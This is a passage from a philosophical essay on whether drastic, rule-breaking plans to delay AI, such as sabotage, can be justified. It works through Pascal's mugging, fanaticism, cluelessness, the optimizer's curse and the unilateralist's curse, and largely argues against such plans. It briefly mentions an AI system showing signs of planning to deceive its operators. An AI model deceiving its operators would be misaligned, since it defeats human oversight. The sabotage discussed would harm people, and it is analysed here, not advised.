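In the third column, pessimism shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion, so the plan does net harm however bad the outlook. A plan that gives a few extra years to researchers who are already close to a solution would fit this column. In the fourth column, the plan becomes worthwhile once fewer than about one world in twenty is hopeful. The argument from desperation is therefore partly right, because a very pessimistic person does have reason to favour plans that would work where everything else fails. A delay of decades might be such a plan, if alignment needs decades of work.

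The usual reasons for calling a world hopeless also count against the plan. If alignment is extremely hard, a short delay will not be enough to solve it. If developers will not listen to warnings, they are also unlikely to stop when asked. If another developer would soon replace any that held back, as Yudkowsky expected, stopping one gains little time. Anyone who argues from these facts that there is nothing to lose has to explain how the plan could still work despite them.

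Anyone who keeps a dangerous plan in reserve until all hope has gone may find that moment hard to recognise. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, somebody at an AI company would see speculative signs that a system was planning to deceive its operators, and that management would find reasons to carry on. People who disagreed about the danger beforehand would probably disagree about what such signs meant.

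### Playing to one's outs

Many readers disliked the phrase "death with dignity" because it sounded like giving up. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted most of the reasoning behind the phrase but proposed a different way of thinking. "Play to your outs" comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing to limit the damage, so it is better to work out which draws could still win and play as if one of them were coming.

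This sounds close to the reasoning that Yudkowsky rejects, and Ladish admits the risk. He tells people not to bet on one unlikely clever scheme, and to look for outs if they have none. He also distinguishes a convenient assumption from a step that must succeed for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several unlikely things to go right, and he thinks it reasonable to work on one of them without knowing whether the others will. The low probability of all five steps succeeding is not a reason to avoid working on one, provided that the work does no damage if the others fail.

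A commenter objected that a card player can know all the outs because the player knows the deck, whereas nobody knows all the outs in the real world. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others that they have not noticed. They can make this mistake just by forgetting to ask whether anyone else might find a better approach. In the terms of the example, they treat a hopeful world as hopeless because they cannot see where the hope would come from. Another commenter argued that if a hundred people without shared leadership each play to their own outs, many of them will work at cross-purposes.

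Ladish replied that he knew of no outs at the time and was working on things that an out might require. He thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than people making dangerous ones. The day before, a leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing Yudkowsky constantly say every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. This is one person's report, and Ladish said he was unsure how large the effect was. But if he is right, discouragement is a side effect that belongs in the calculation with the others.

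The commenter largely agreed but pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so advice that inspires many good plans and a few terrible ones could still do net harm. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. This is limited comfort, since the cult still killed people. Incompetence also makes a plan more likely to fail, and in the earlier example, all of the loss came from failure. The relative ease of devising harmful plans is a good reason to encourage planning in general while scrutinizing each drastic plan closely.

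### Side effects and broken rules

Defending drastic plans in the comments, rank-biserial complained that Yudkowsky's post assumes no rule-breaking strategy will work. The complaint reflects a suspicion that critics of such plans are simply uncomfortable with breaking rules, and that they invent bad side effects to make their discomfort look like calculation.

One way to test the charge is to see whether the critics make the same objection to plans that break no rules. Yudkowsky does, advising against running through the streets wailing about doom, which is lawful and hurts nobody directly. He argues that the public would come to associate belief in the danger with people who cannot control their emotions, leaving everyone worse placed if an unexpected hope appeared. His replies about piled-up assumptions and untested fields apply equally to a legal research project.

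Another test is whether the alleged side effects are specific enough to check. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Some people immediately think of insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, the damage to the robbers' reputation, and what would happen if everyone robbed banks for causes they thought good. Others feel that robbery is wrong but don't count these things as consequences, so they conclude that a calculation would favour it. Yudkowsky argues that their calculation leaves out most of the bad consequences. He also argues that if good people lie to gain support, nobody has reason to believe them when they later need cooperation in a hurry.

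Discomfort may also be evidence. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* warns that if an action is far outside normal behaviour and looks bad to many people, it probably is bad. *Ethical Injunctions* argues for a stricter rule, that people should never murder an innocent person who has helped them, even if it is the right thing to do, because it is far more likely that they have made a mistake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10 of every 1,000 tempting proposals to break a serious moral rule are justified, and that a careful person judges each proposal correctly 90% of the time. That person will approve 9 of the justified proposals and 99 of the others, so 11 out of every 12 approvals will be mistakes. Rejecting every proposal would prevent those 99 mistakes but would also lose the 9 justified proposals.

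The charge is stronger against the claim that no rule-breaking plan could ever help. Yudkowsky comes close to saying this, and he relies on a general sense of how such schemes turn out instead of examining them one by one. Some plan might break a rule and have only small side effects. An opponent who still rejects it should say that they are relying on the rule itself, or on the harm to the people involved.

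## Very small chances of very large gains

Even if a rule-breaking plan has only small side effects and its backers have estimated its odds correctly, those odds may be so long that acting on them seems absurd. In the 2022 exchange, rank-biserial was willing to adopt such plans for "+1e-5 odds of success", most simply read as one extra chance in 100,000 that humanity survives.

### How the future outweighs the present

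As an illustration, if humanity survives and ten billion people are alive at any one time for the next billion years, each living for a century, the future holds 10¹⁷ lives, or 100 quadrillion. A plan with one chance in 100,000 of saving that future would save a trillion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. If the plan killed a million people, their deaths would cancel only a millionth of the expected gain.

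| Added chance of survival | Expected lives saved, counting 8 billion people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 10¹⁷ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 1 quadrillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | Less than a millionth | 10 |

The argument depends heavily on counting future people. If only people now alive count, a plan that killed 100,000 of them for a one in 100,000 chance of success would be expected to kill more people than it saved. If future people count equally, almost any chance of success is enough to justify the plan. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, describes the same reasoning as the basis of longtermism, the view that the far future is what matters most morally. She adds that something seems wrong with a theory in which very small chances of huge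 gains determine what we should do.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the best-known illustration of the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. When Pascal refuses, the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers him extra days of happy life. Pascal values each extra happy day equally, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one such day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal's expected gain is 100 days for giving up the equivalent of one. He can find no flaw in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

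Yudkowsky had named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and wrote there that he had no satisfactory resolution. Rejecting infinite values does not help, since every quantity in the story is finite.

Pascal has a good defence at first. He gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of repaying ten times the money, but a much smaller chance of repaying 2,000 times. If his trust always fell as fast as the promises grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. The mugger avoids this by asking for a single probability that covers every promise, however extravagant. The defence is also weaker against a plan to delay AI, because the size of the future does not depend on whether the person proposing the plan can be trusted. One can doubt that humanity would last a billion years, but only extreme doubt would cancel a number like 10¹⁷.

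In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger who claims no magical powers asks for a pint in a pub. The mugger's argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. Anyone who would act on every such chance could be persuaded to make the same purchase repeatedly.

### Fanaticism

Decision theorists use the word fanaticism for the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough gain can beat any certain modest good. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it precisely. For any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that

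**a chance *ε* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.**

This definition does not specify how large *V* has to be, so even if fanaticism is true, 10¹⁷ lives may not be enough to justify a plan with one chance in 100,000. To show that they are enough, an advocate also needs a rule for trading size against probability, such as maximising expected value. If fanaticism is false, some chances are too small for a future of any size to outweigh certain costs, and the advocate has to show that one in 100,000 is not one of them.

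Most people find fanaticism absurd. Wilkinson gives this reaction little weight because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1 million.

The simplest argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After about 11,500 trades the chance is down to one in 100,000. After 50,000 it is below one in 10²¹, and the person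 almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has unwelcome implications here. On a reckless theory, which is very nearly a fanatical one, every trade in the series is worth making. If a theory is timid, at least one trade is not worth making, so at some point no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to deny this, and concentrate on the drawbacks of timidity and recklessness.

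### What it costs to refuse

Anyone who refuses one of the devil's trades has to explain why they stopped there. Wilkinson argues that there is no good place to stop. Suppose someone holds that no payoff at odds of one in 100,000 is better than saving ten lives for certain. There are two possibilities:

- Some payoff at those odds is better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying every number in this comparison by ten gives a choice with the same structure, but the person now has to rank the options the other way round, although each life is worth as much as before.
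- No payoff at those odds is better than any certain benefit, however slight. Then somewhere between one in 100,000 and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that saving an astronomical number of lives at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher.

Wilkinson's next argument concerns events that nobody can now change. Suppose a person who wants the world to contain as much good as possible is unsure how well life went in ancient Egypt. This uncertainty is the same whatever the person chooses, so it should not affect a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-100,000 chance of an enormous gain. But if the uncertainty is wide enough, saving one life barely changes the chance that the world's total value passes any given mark, and the gamble gives a better chance of passing every mark. Even people who reject fanaticism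 usually accept that such an option is better. For these odds, the uncertainty is wide enough if it follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with a scale of at least 100,000 lives.

So a person who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the gamble because of what they don't know about Egypt. This is even stranger if research could remove the uncertainty. In Wilkinson's version, the person could spend years studying the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. They know in advance that, whatever they found, they would conclude the gamble was no better, but they have to rank it higher until they do the research.

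According to Wilkinson, Christian Tarsney has argued that people's real uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is great enough to produce the same result for many gambles with odds down to at least one in a billion. If so, rejecting fanaticism would not be enough to dismiss a plan with one chance in 100,000.

### What it costs to accept

Recklessness has serious problems too. One comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible payoff adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and the gamble is better than any amount it could pay. Someone who played it would therefore want to trade their winnings, however large, for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory must either allow a gamble of this kind or give up the even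 more basic principle that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens.

They also show that a reckless person becomes obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than a guaranteed good, the same chance of an infinite payoff is better still. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that, because nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible, fanaticism suggests people should devote themselves entirely to chasing tiny chances of it. This is awkward for anyone who uses fanaticism to defend a desperate plan about AI. The 10¹⁷ lives are finite in number, so any project with a slightly better chance of producing infinite value would take priority, however strange.

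Both positions have uncomfortable implications, and the theory does not settle whether a one-in-100,000 chance is enough to justify acting. It does show that refusing to act on such a chance is not simply an arithmetic mistake.

### Ignoring chances below a threshold

The most direct way to be timid is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the payoff. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). One of Monton's reasons is that people live only once. Maximising expected value does best on average over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough for gambles with tiny chances to average out. Wilkinson finds this more convincing for a person's own interests than for morality, because countless people make decisions that affect the world and some of their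 long shots will succeed.

How far this applies to saving the world depends on how independent the plans are. If 100,000 people each tried a plan with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Pruss (2022) would discount small chances when choosing a whole policy instead of a single act, so that a small chance counts if it comes up often enough. But plans that rest on the same assumption will mostly fail together, and each drastic plan would add its own damage.

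*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* notes that people have said comparatively little about where to set the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas happen to use 0.00001 as an example, the same figure as rank-biserial's. With that threshold, a 0.000009 chance of saving the future counts for almost nothing, but a 0.000011 chance of saving a large enough future outweighs any certain good. The backers of a plan could move it across the threshold by slightly changing their estimate.

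The result can also depend on how people describe the outcomes. "The plan saves the world" might have a probability above the threshold even if each particular way of saving it falls below it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who uses a threshold will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something far worse. A threshold can therefore make a dangerous plan look better as well as worse, because someone who ignores a one-in-a-million chance that a plan saves humanity must also ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it causes extinction.

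A more careful version ignores the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties. This avoids the problem with descriptions but still requires a sharp cutoff. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure, including this one, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

Petra Kosonen's *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024) shows that people who treat probabilities below some threshold as zero can fall victim to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave them worse off for certain. One cause is that they violate Independence. This principle implies that if saving a thousand lives is better than saving one, then a one-in-a-million chance of saving a thousand is better than the same chance of saving one, but someone who treats both chances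 as zero sees no difference. She concludes that this undermines the case for discounting. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she also says that people who ignore tiny probabilities should still be longtermists. Someone who uses a threshold can therefore reject a particular long shot and still care about the far future.

### Chances that are small but not tiny

Many backers of long shots can avoid this debate by pointing out that a 1% or 0.1% chance is not tiny in the relevant sense. People insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen, and few would call that fanatical. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss, and he calls ignoring such a risk clearly foolish.

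Much smaller chances can matter too. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road in the UK without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million risk of serious injury, which is close to rank-biserial's figure. Someone who did it once a day for seventy years would have nearly a one-in-five chance of serious injury. If people ignored each crossing's risk because it was so small, they would never have a reason to look. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on long-odds causes with voting in an election, where one vote will almost certainly not decide the result.

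The comparison with road safety works best when the probability rests on evidence. Estimates of the risk of crossing a road start from injury counts, whereas rank-biserial admitted to being poorly calibrated for probabilities below 1%.

The reply covers fewer plans than it seems to, because what matters is a plan's chance of saving the world, which is smaller than its chance of causing a delay. In the earlier lottery model with AGI ten years away, a twenty-year halt adds about 27 percentage points to the chance of saving the world if developers use the solution, so a campaign with a 4% chance of achieving such a halt adds about 1 point. The reply covers that campaign, and a volunteer can reasonably see their small contribution as part of it, much as a voter does. It does not cover a lone act with a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining three years, which adds only about a one-in-21,000 chance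 of saving the world.

Insurance is a poor model for a drastic plan because its price is known in advance, like that of a lottery ticket, while the plan's harms are not. A saboteur also imposes those harms on other people, unlike a householder who pays for their own insurance. The reply shows that a 1% chance deserves weight, but not that the plan does more good than harm.

### The same chance of doing harm

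If a 0.001% chance that a plan saves the world is large enough to count, so is a 0.001% chance that it destroys whatever hope remains. Fanaticism, as Russell (2021) defines it in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, covers disasters as well as gains. It holds that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

Let *a* be the chance that the plan saves a world that would otherwise be lost, *b* the chance that it dooms a world that would otherwise survive, and *N* the number of future lives. Then

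**Expected change in future lives = (a − b) × N**

With *N* at 10¹⁷ and *a* at 1 in 100,000, the plan gains 100 billion lives in expectation if *b* is 0.9 in 100,000 and loses 100 billion if *b* is 1.1 in 100,000. A larger *N* never changes the sign, which depends on which of these two very small chances is larger. For a plan that nobody has tried, there is usually no evidence about that.

One response is to assume that the chance of a huge gain from handing over the wallet is cancelled by an equal chance of a huge gain from keeping it. Pascal could say that some other stranger might reward him just as richly for refusing. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, helps to show when this is reasonable. She uses the term "simple cluelessness" for cases where people have no reason to think that an act's unforeseeable effects are more likely to make things better than worse. Helping an old lady across the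 road might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century, but refraining might do so by an equally plausible chain of events. People should therefore give the two possibilities equal probability and decide by the effects they can foresee. Similarly, a campaigner choosing between a morning and an afternoon train can ignore the possibility that either one could set off events that save or doom humanity.

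People face complex cluelessness when they have reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. Most drastic plans to delay AI put people in this position. Sabotage might give researchers time they badly need, but it might also start an arms race, or discredit the people warning about AI just before governments were ready to listen. These effects have separate causes, and nothing guarantees that their probabilities are equal. Barrett makes a similar point about infinite payoffs, where he thinks it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the chances cancelled exactly every time.

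*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If so, people may not be entitled to assume that the chances cancel even in the old lady's case, and the backers of a desperate plan would be no better off.

Complex cluelessness means that the vast future can't be counted as a reason for a drastic plan. That reason was supposed to outweigh the harm to people now, which is often much more certain than either of the tiny chances. The plan could still be right, since *a* could be larger than *b* and doing nothing could be the fatal choice. Other long shots, such as standing for election in a small district, are easier to judge because there are few ways in which losing could doom the world.

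## Errors in the estimate, and many people free to act alone

Someone has to estimate a plan's odds, which the debate over tiny chances takes as given, and the estimate may be badly wrong if nobody has tried the plan. Even if estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, the plans that people carry out will on average be worse than they looked, because a high estimate makes a plan more likely to be carried out. One person may compare several plans and choose the most promising, or several people may judge the same plan and the most optimistic of them may go ahead with it.

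### The best-looking plan

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the individual estimates are unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and usually both contribute.

In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. The overestimate grows with the number of options.

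| Equally good plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose that ten plans to delay AI would each lower the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, and that the estimates of their effects have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will appear to raise the chance of survival by about 0.05 points. There is an 82% chance that at least one of these harmful plans will look beneficial.

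The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then often ranks first on merit, but it does not disappear quickly. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler considered three options, each truly one standard deviation better than the next. The best option ranks first 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54, not the 0.22 they originally reported.

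People who think about desperate measures rarely write down ten numbers and compare them. But Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal choices between charities also combine uncertain judgements with a search for the best option. Someone who finds a fatal flaw in each of nine schemes and then thinks of a tenth that seems to work has done the same, even though only one plan may be left to discuss. In the 2022 exchange, rank-biserial went through at least six plans.

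### Correcting the estimate

The usual remedy is Bayesian. One starts from a prior, which is a view of how well plans of this kind generally turn out, and moves the estimate towards it. The less reliable the estimate, the further it should move. If the true values and the errors both follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, then

**corrected estimate = w × x + (1 − w) × m, with w = s² / (s² + e²)**

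Here *x* is the original estimate, *m* is the average value of such plans, *s* is the standard deviation of their true values, and *e* is the standard deviation of the errors. If ten plans have the same true value, *s* and *w* are both zero, so the best-looking plan gets the same corrected value as the others.

Suppose that drastic plans lower the survival chance by 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Someone estimates that a new plan would raise it by 0.3 points, with an error of 0.4. The weight *w* on this estimate is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1, a loss of 0.02 points.

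The result changed sign only because the average plan in this example does harm. If *m* were zero, the correction would only shrink the gain to 0.06 points, and the plan would still look worthwhile unless it also hurt people or used up resources. Critics of drastic plans therefore need a reason to think these plans usually do harm. Yudkowsky's heavy discount on schemes that look likely to work is an informal version of this correction, and it needs the same support.

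A wrong prior can also mislead. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found in simulations that a correction of this type works best when the prior is right, and overcorrects when the true effects are larger than the prior assumes. An excellent plan of an unfamiliar kind would be the most underrated as a result. How much the error matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that finding the best option calls for a different correction than learning how good the chosen option is. Someone who had to carry out one of ten plans would only need to find the best one, but someone free to do nothing also needs to know whether that plan is better than doing nothing.

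### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this correction in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) to criticize people who choose by rough calculation. He criticized, for example, the claim that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best because any imaginable chance of success is enough.

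He begins with restaurants, where most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over a perfect 5 from three, but someone who took the averages literally would choose the one with three reviews. A website that ranks beers deals with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's ratings, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with a single five-star review then scores about 3.8, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.9.

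He then applies the same reasoning to Pascal's mugging. Suppose that the value of a person's actions has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Somebody claims that a new action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. The corrected value is

**X / (X² + 1)**

which is about 0.1 when *X* is 10 and about 0.01 when *X* is 100. Under these assumptions, a larger claim makes the action less attractive. People often think they are being cautious if they allow a 99.99% chance that the whole estimate is worthless. If *X* is a million, that still leaves an expected value of 100, whereas Karnofsky's formula leaves one millionth.

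Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the charity Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that people should correct their estimates, but he thought a normal distribution was wrong for cases like the mugger's. This objection is serious because the conclusion that huge claims deserve almost no weight follows from the normal distribution, which treats an action a million times as important as a typical one as practically impossible. A few political and scientific decisions have affected hundreds of millions of people, and a normal distribution fitted to everyday acts would rule them out. With a distribution that makes extreme values less rare, a large claim could keep much more of its weight.

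Backers of a plan about AI are mostly guessing how much it would change the chance of survival. One can avoid most of this dispute by correcting that estimate instead of the number of future lives.

Karnofsky doubts that rough formulas are a good way to maximise expected value, though he does not reject that goal. He trusts his informal objections to such formulas more than his own mathematics. Two of his working rules apply directly to drastic plans. He wants more evidence for actions that require more of him, and he gives much more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis support it. A lone plotter will find the second rule hard to satisfy, since they have to keep the plan secret from most of the people who could check it.

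### When anyone can act alone

The same error arises whether one person judges ten plans or ten people judge one plan. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) deals with the second case. If each person can act alone, whether the plan goes ahead depends on the most favourable judgement, however many people disagree.

One example is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

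Another of their examples is closer to the argument for desperate measures. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He first decided to tell nobody, because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later believed that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

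Their model has *N* people who all want only the common good. An act has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each person estimates it with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one person carries out a harmful act is

**1 − F(−V)ᴺ**

Suppose errors in judging the act's value follow a normal distribution, and its true value is one standard deviation below zero. *F*(1) is 0.841, so each person has a 16% chance of wrongly approving the act. With five people, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58%, and with twenty it is 97%.

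| True harm, in standard deviations of judgement error | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 13% |

In the model, nobody is selfish or biased towards acting. A few people are enough to make it very likely that someone will carry out a good act. If the act's true value is one standard deviation above zero, the chance that all five people reject it is only about one in 10,000. Adding more people beyond five mainly makes harmful acts more likely.

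The table measures harm in standard deviations of people's errors. When everyone understands an act well, errors are small, so even a moderate harm may be three standard deviations from looking good. Errors about an untried plan to delay AI could be large enough that even a severe harm is within one standard deviation of looking good. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that rare disasters leave little data, so people must rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions, which makes the curse worse.

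### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity". When people act for the common good and any of them could act alone, each should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's tendency to act too often. The principle applies equally when any one person can block something. They describe three ways of following it, suited to different circumstances.

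If the people involved know one another and can talk freely, they can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This could work for activists deciding whether to hold a risky protest. It fails when people cannot identify each other, when sharing the information is itself dangerous, or when they still disagree after a full discussion.

People who cannot talk to each other can require a higher estimate before they act. A careful bidder at an auction knows that the winner has usually overestimated the prize, so she bids less. Similarly, a person considering a drastic act should ask how good it would be given that everyone else who could do it has decided not to. In one version of the model, plans are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary as much as the errors in people's estimates. A person who is the only one able to act should then do so on any estimate above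 zero. With two people the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it rises to 1.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works out how perfectly rational people would behave. Suppose fifteen scientists could each publish a risky paper, and each has a private impression of whether publishing would be good that is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their own impressions, a paper that would be harmful gets published almost 99% of the time. A rational scientist notices that the decision matters only if the other fourteen have stayed silent, which suggests that they think publishing is a bad idea. But if all fifteen stay silent for this reason, their silence is no evidence of what they think. The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only about 15% of the time.

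A harmful paper then still appears about 43% of the time, and a good one goes unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. In this example, private caution is much better than none but much worse than a vote. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that real people can do such calculations, although the post cites a study in which companies bidding in federal auctions came impressively close.

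Under the third approach, people keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. They can obey existing laws and customs, if general obedience would lift the curse, or hold a majority vote and accept the result. If neither is possible, they can imagine such a vote and act only if they expect a majority in favour. Laws are the simplest guide for a private person considering sabotage, since they already forbid it. They are less help to a government, because where no international law applies, the most optimistic country can still go ahead alone.

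A group can also create a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, to gain time to discuss its safety. The halt lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for resuming the work.

It is not obvious who should vote. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a case in which two of the three people able to carry out an act support it, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They leave the question open, but a vote among a few would-be saboteurs would be a strange way to settle a matter that affects everyone.

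### Shared opinions

The percentages in the table are correct only if people's errors are independent, but people worried about AI read the same essays and talk to each other. If twenty people take their opinions from four independent sources, the chance that at least one approves the harmful act is about 50%, the same as for four independent people, instead of 97%. If all twenty share one opinion, the chance falls to 16%.

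When people's judgements are correlated, the curse is weaker, but so are the remedies. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagined that 90% of a population takes its view from the same guru. Their agreement looks like a large majority but reflects one person's judgement, and the other 10% may have better evidence if they reached their views separately. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

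People who share opinions may also share a bias. If everyone in a pessimistic group overrates drastic plans by half a standard deviation, each person has a 31% chance of wrongly approving the harmful act in the example, and the chance that at least one of five approves it is 84%. A vote within the group would not correct the bias, so anyone considering such a plan should also consult people who do not share the group's assumptions.

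### Good acts done alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity does more damage than the curse. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. People already have strong reasons not to defy a group, such as loyalty and fear of punishment, and a principle of conformity would add another.

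Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the principle might have done harm if people had always followed it, and that it seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. An earlier version, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), also said it was embarrassing that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

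Several of the famous cases also fall outside the model, which assumes that everyone wants the common good and disagrees only about how to achieve it. The slaveholders who opposed Tubman were not pursuing the common good. Semmelweis's proposal was easy to test and to abandon if it failed. Petrov avoided setting off an irreversible response. A drastic plan to delay AI typically differs on all of these points, since many of its opponents also want humanity to survive, nobody can test it safely, and its effects may be permanent.

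The objection is stronger for people inside AI companies. According to the 2013 paper, one danger of conformity is that it can help already powerful groups, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, hold together. An employee who has evidence that a system is dangerous might expect colleagues with the same access to vote against revealing it. Including the public in the imagined vote could reverse the result, as Bostrom and his co-authors suggest for Ellsberg.

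Armstrong objects instead that society often copes with the curse without anyone having to think about it. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch the dangers. He therefore thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He considers that future AI fits all three categories.

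### Developers and saboteurs

His argument applies first to the companies that build AI. If several of them could build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to build it, and the rest of humanity has not agreed to the risk. Someone who wants to stop the companies by force may ask why their opponents need anyone's consent when the companies did not get it.

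The curse gives a reason to distrust the developers' decision, but it does not justify trying to stop them. Bostrom and his co-authors treat blocking a project as the same kind of problem. If any one of many people can try to stop a project, the person who does so will tend to be the one who most overrates the benefits of stopping it. Suppose that five companies could build a dangerous AI and twenty people could sabotage it, and that each act is harmful by one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates. Sabotage can be harmful even when the AI is dangerous, for instance if it starts an arms race. With independent errors, there is a 58% chance that somebody builds the system and a 97% chance that somebody is willing to sabotage it. The chance of both is 56%, so if somebody wrongly builds the system, somebody else will usually be willing to add to the harm by sabotaging it.

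Overconfident developers and overconfident saboteurs would cancel each other out only if sabotage worked like a veto, stopping the project and having no other effect. In the model, an attempt to undo someone else's act can instead become a costly tug-of-war.

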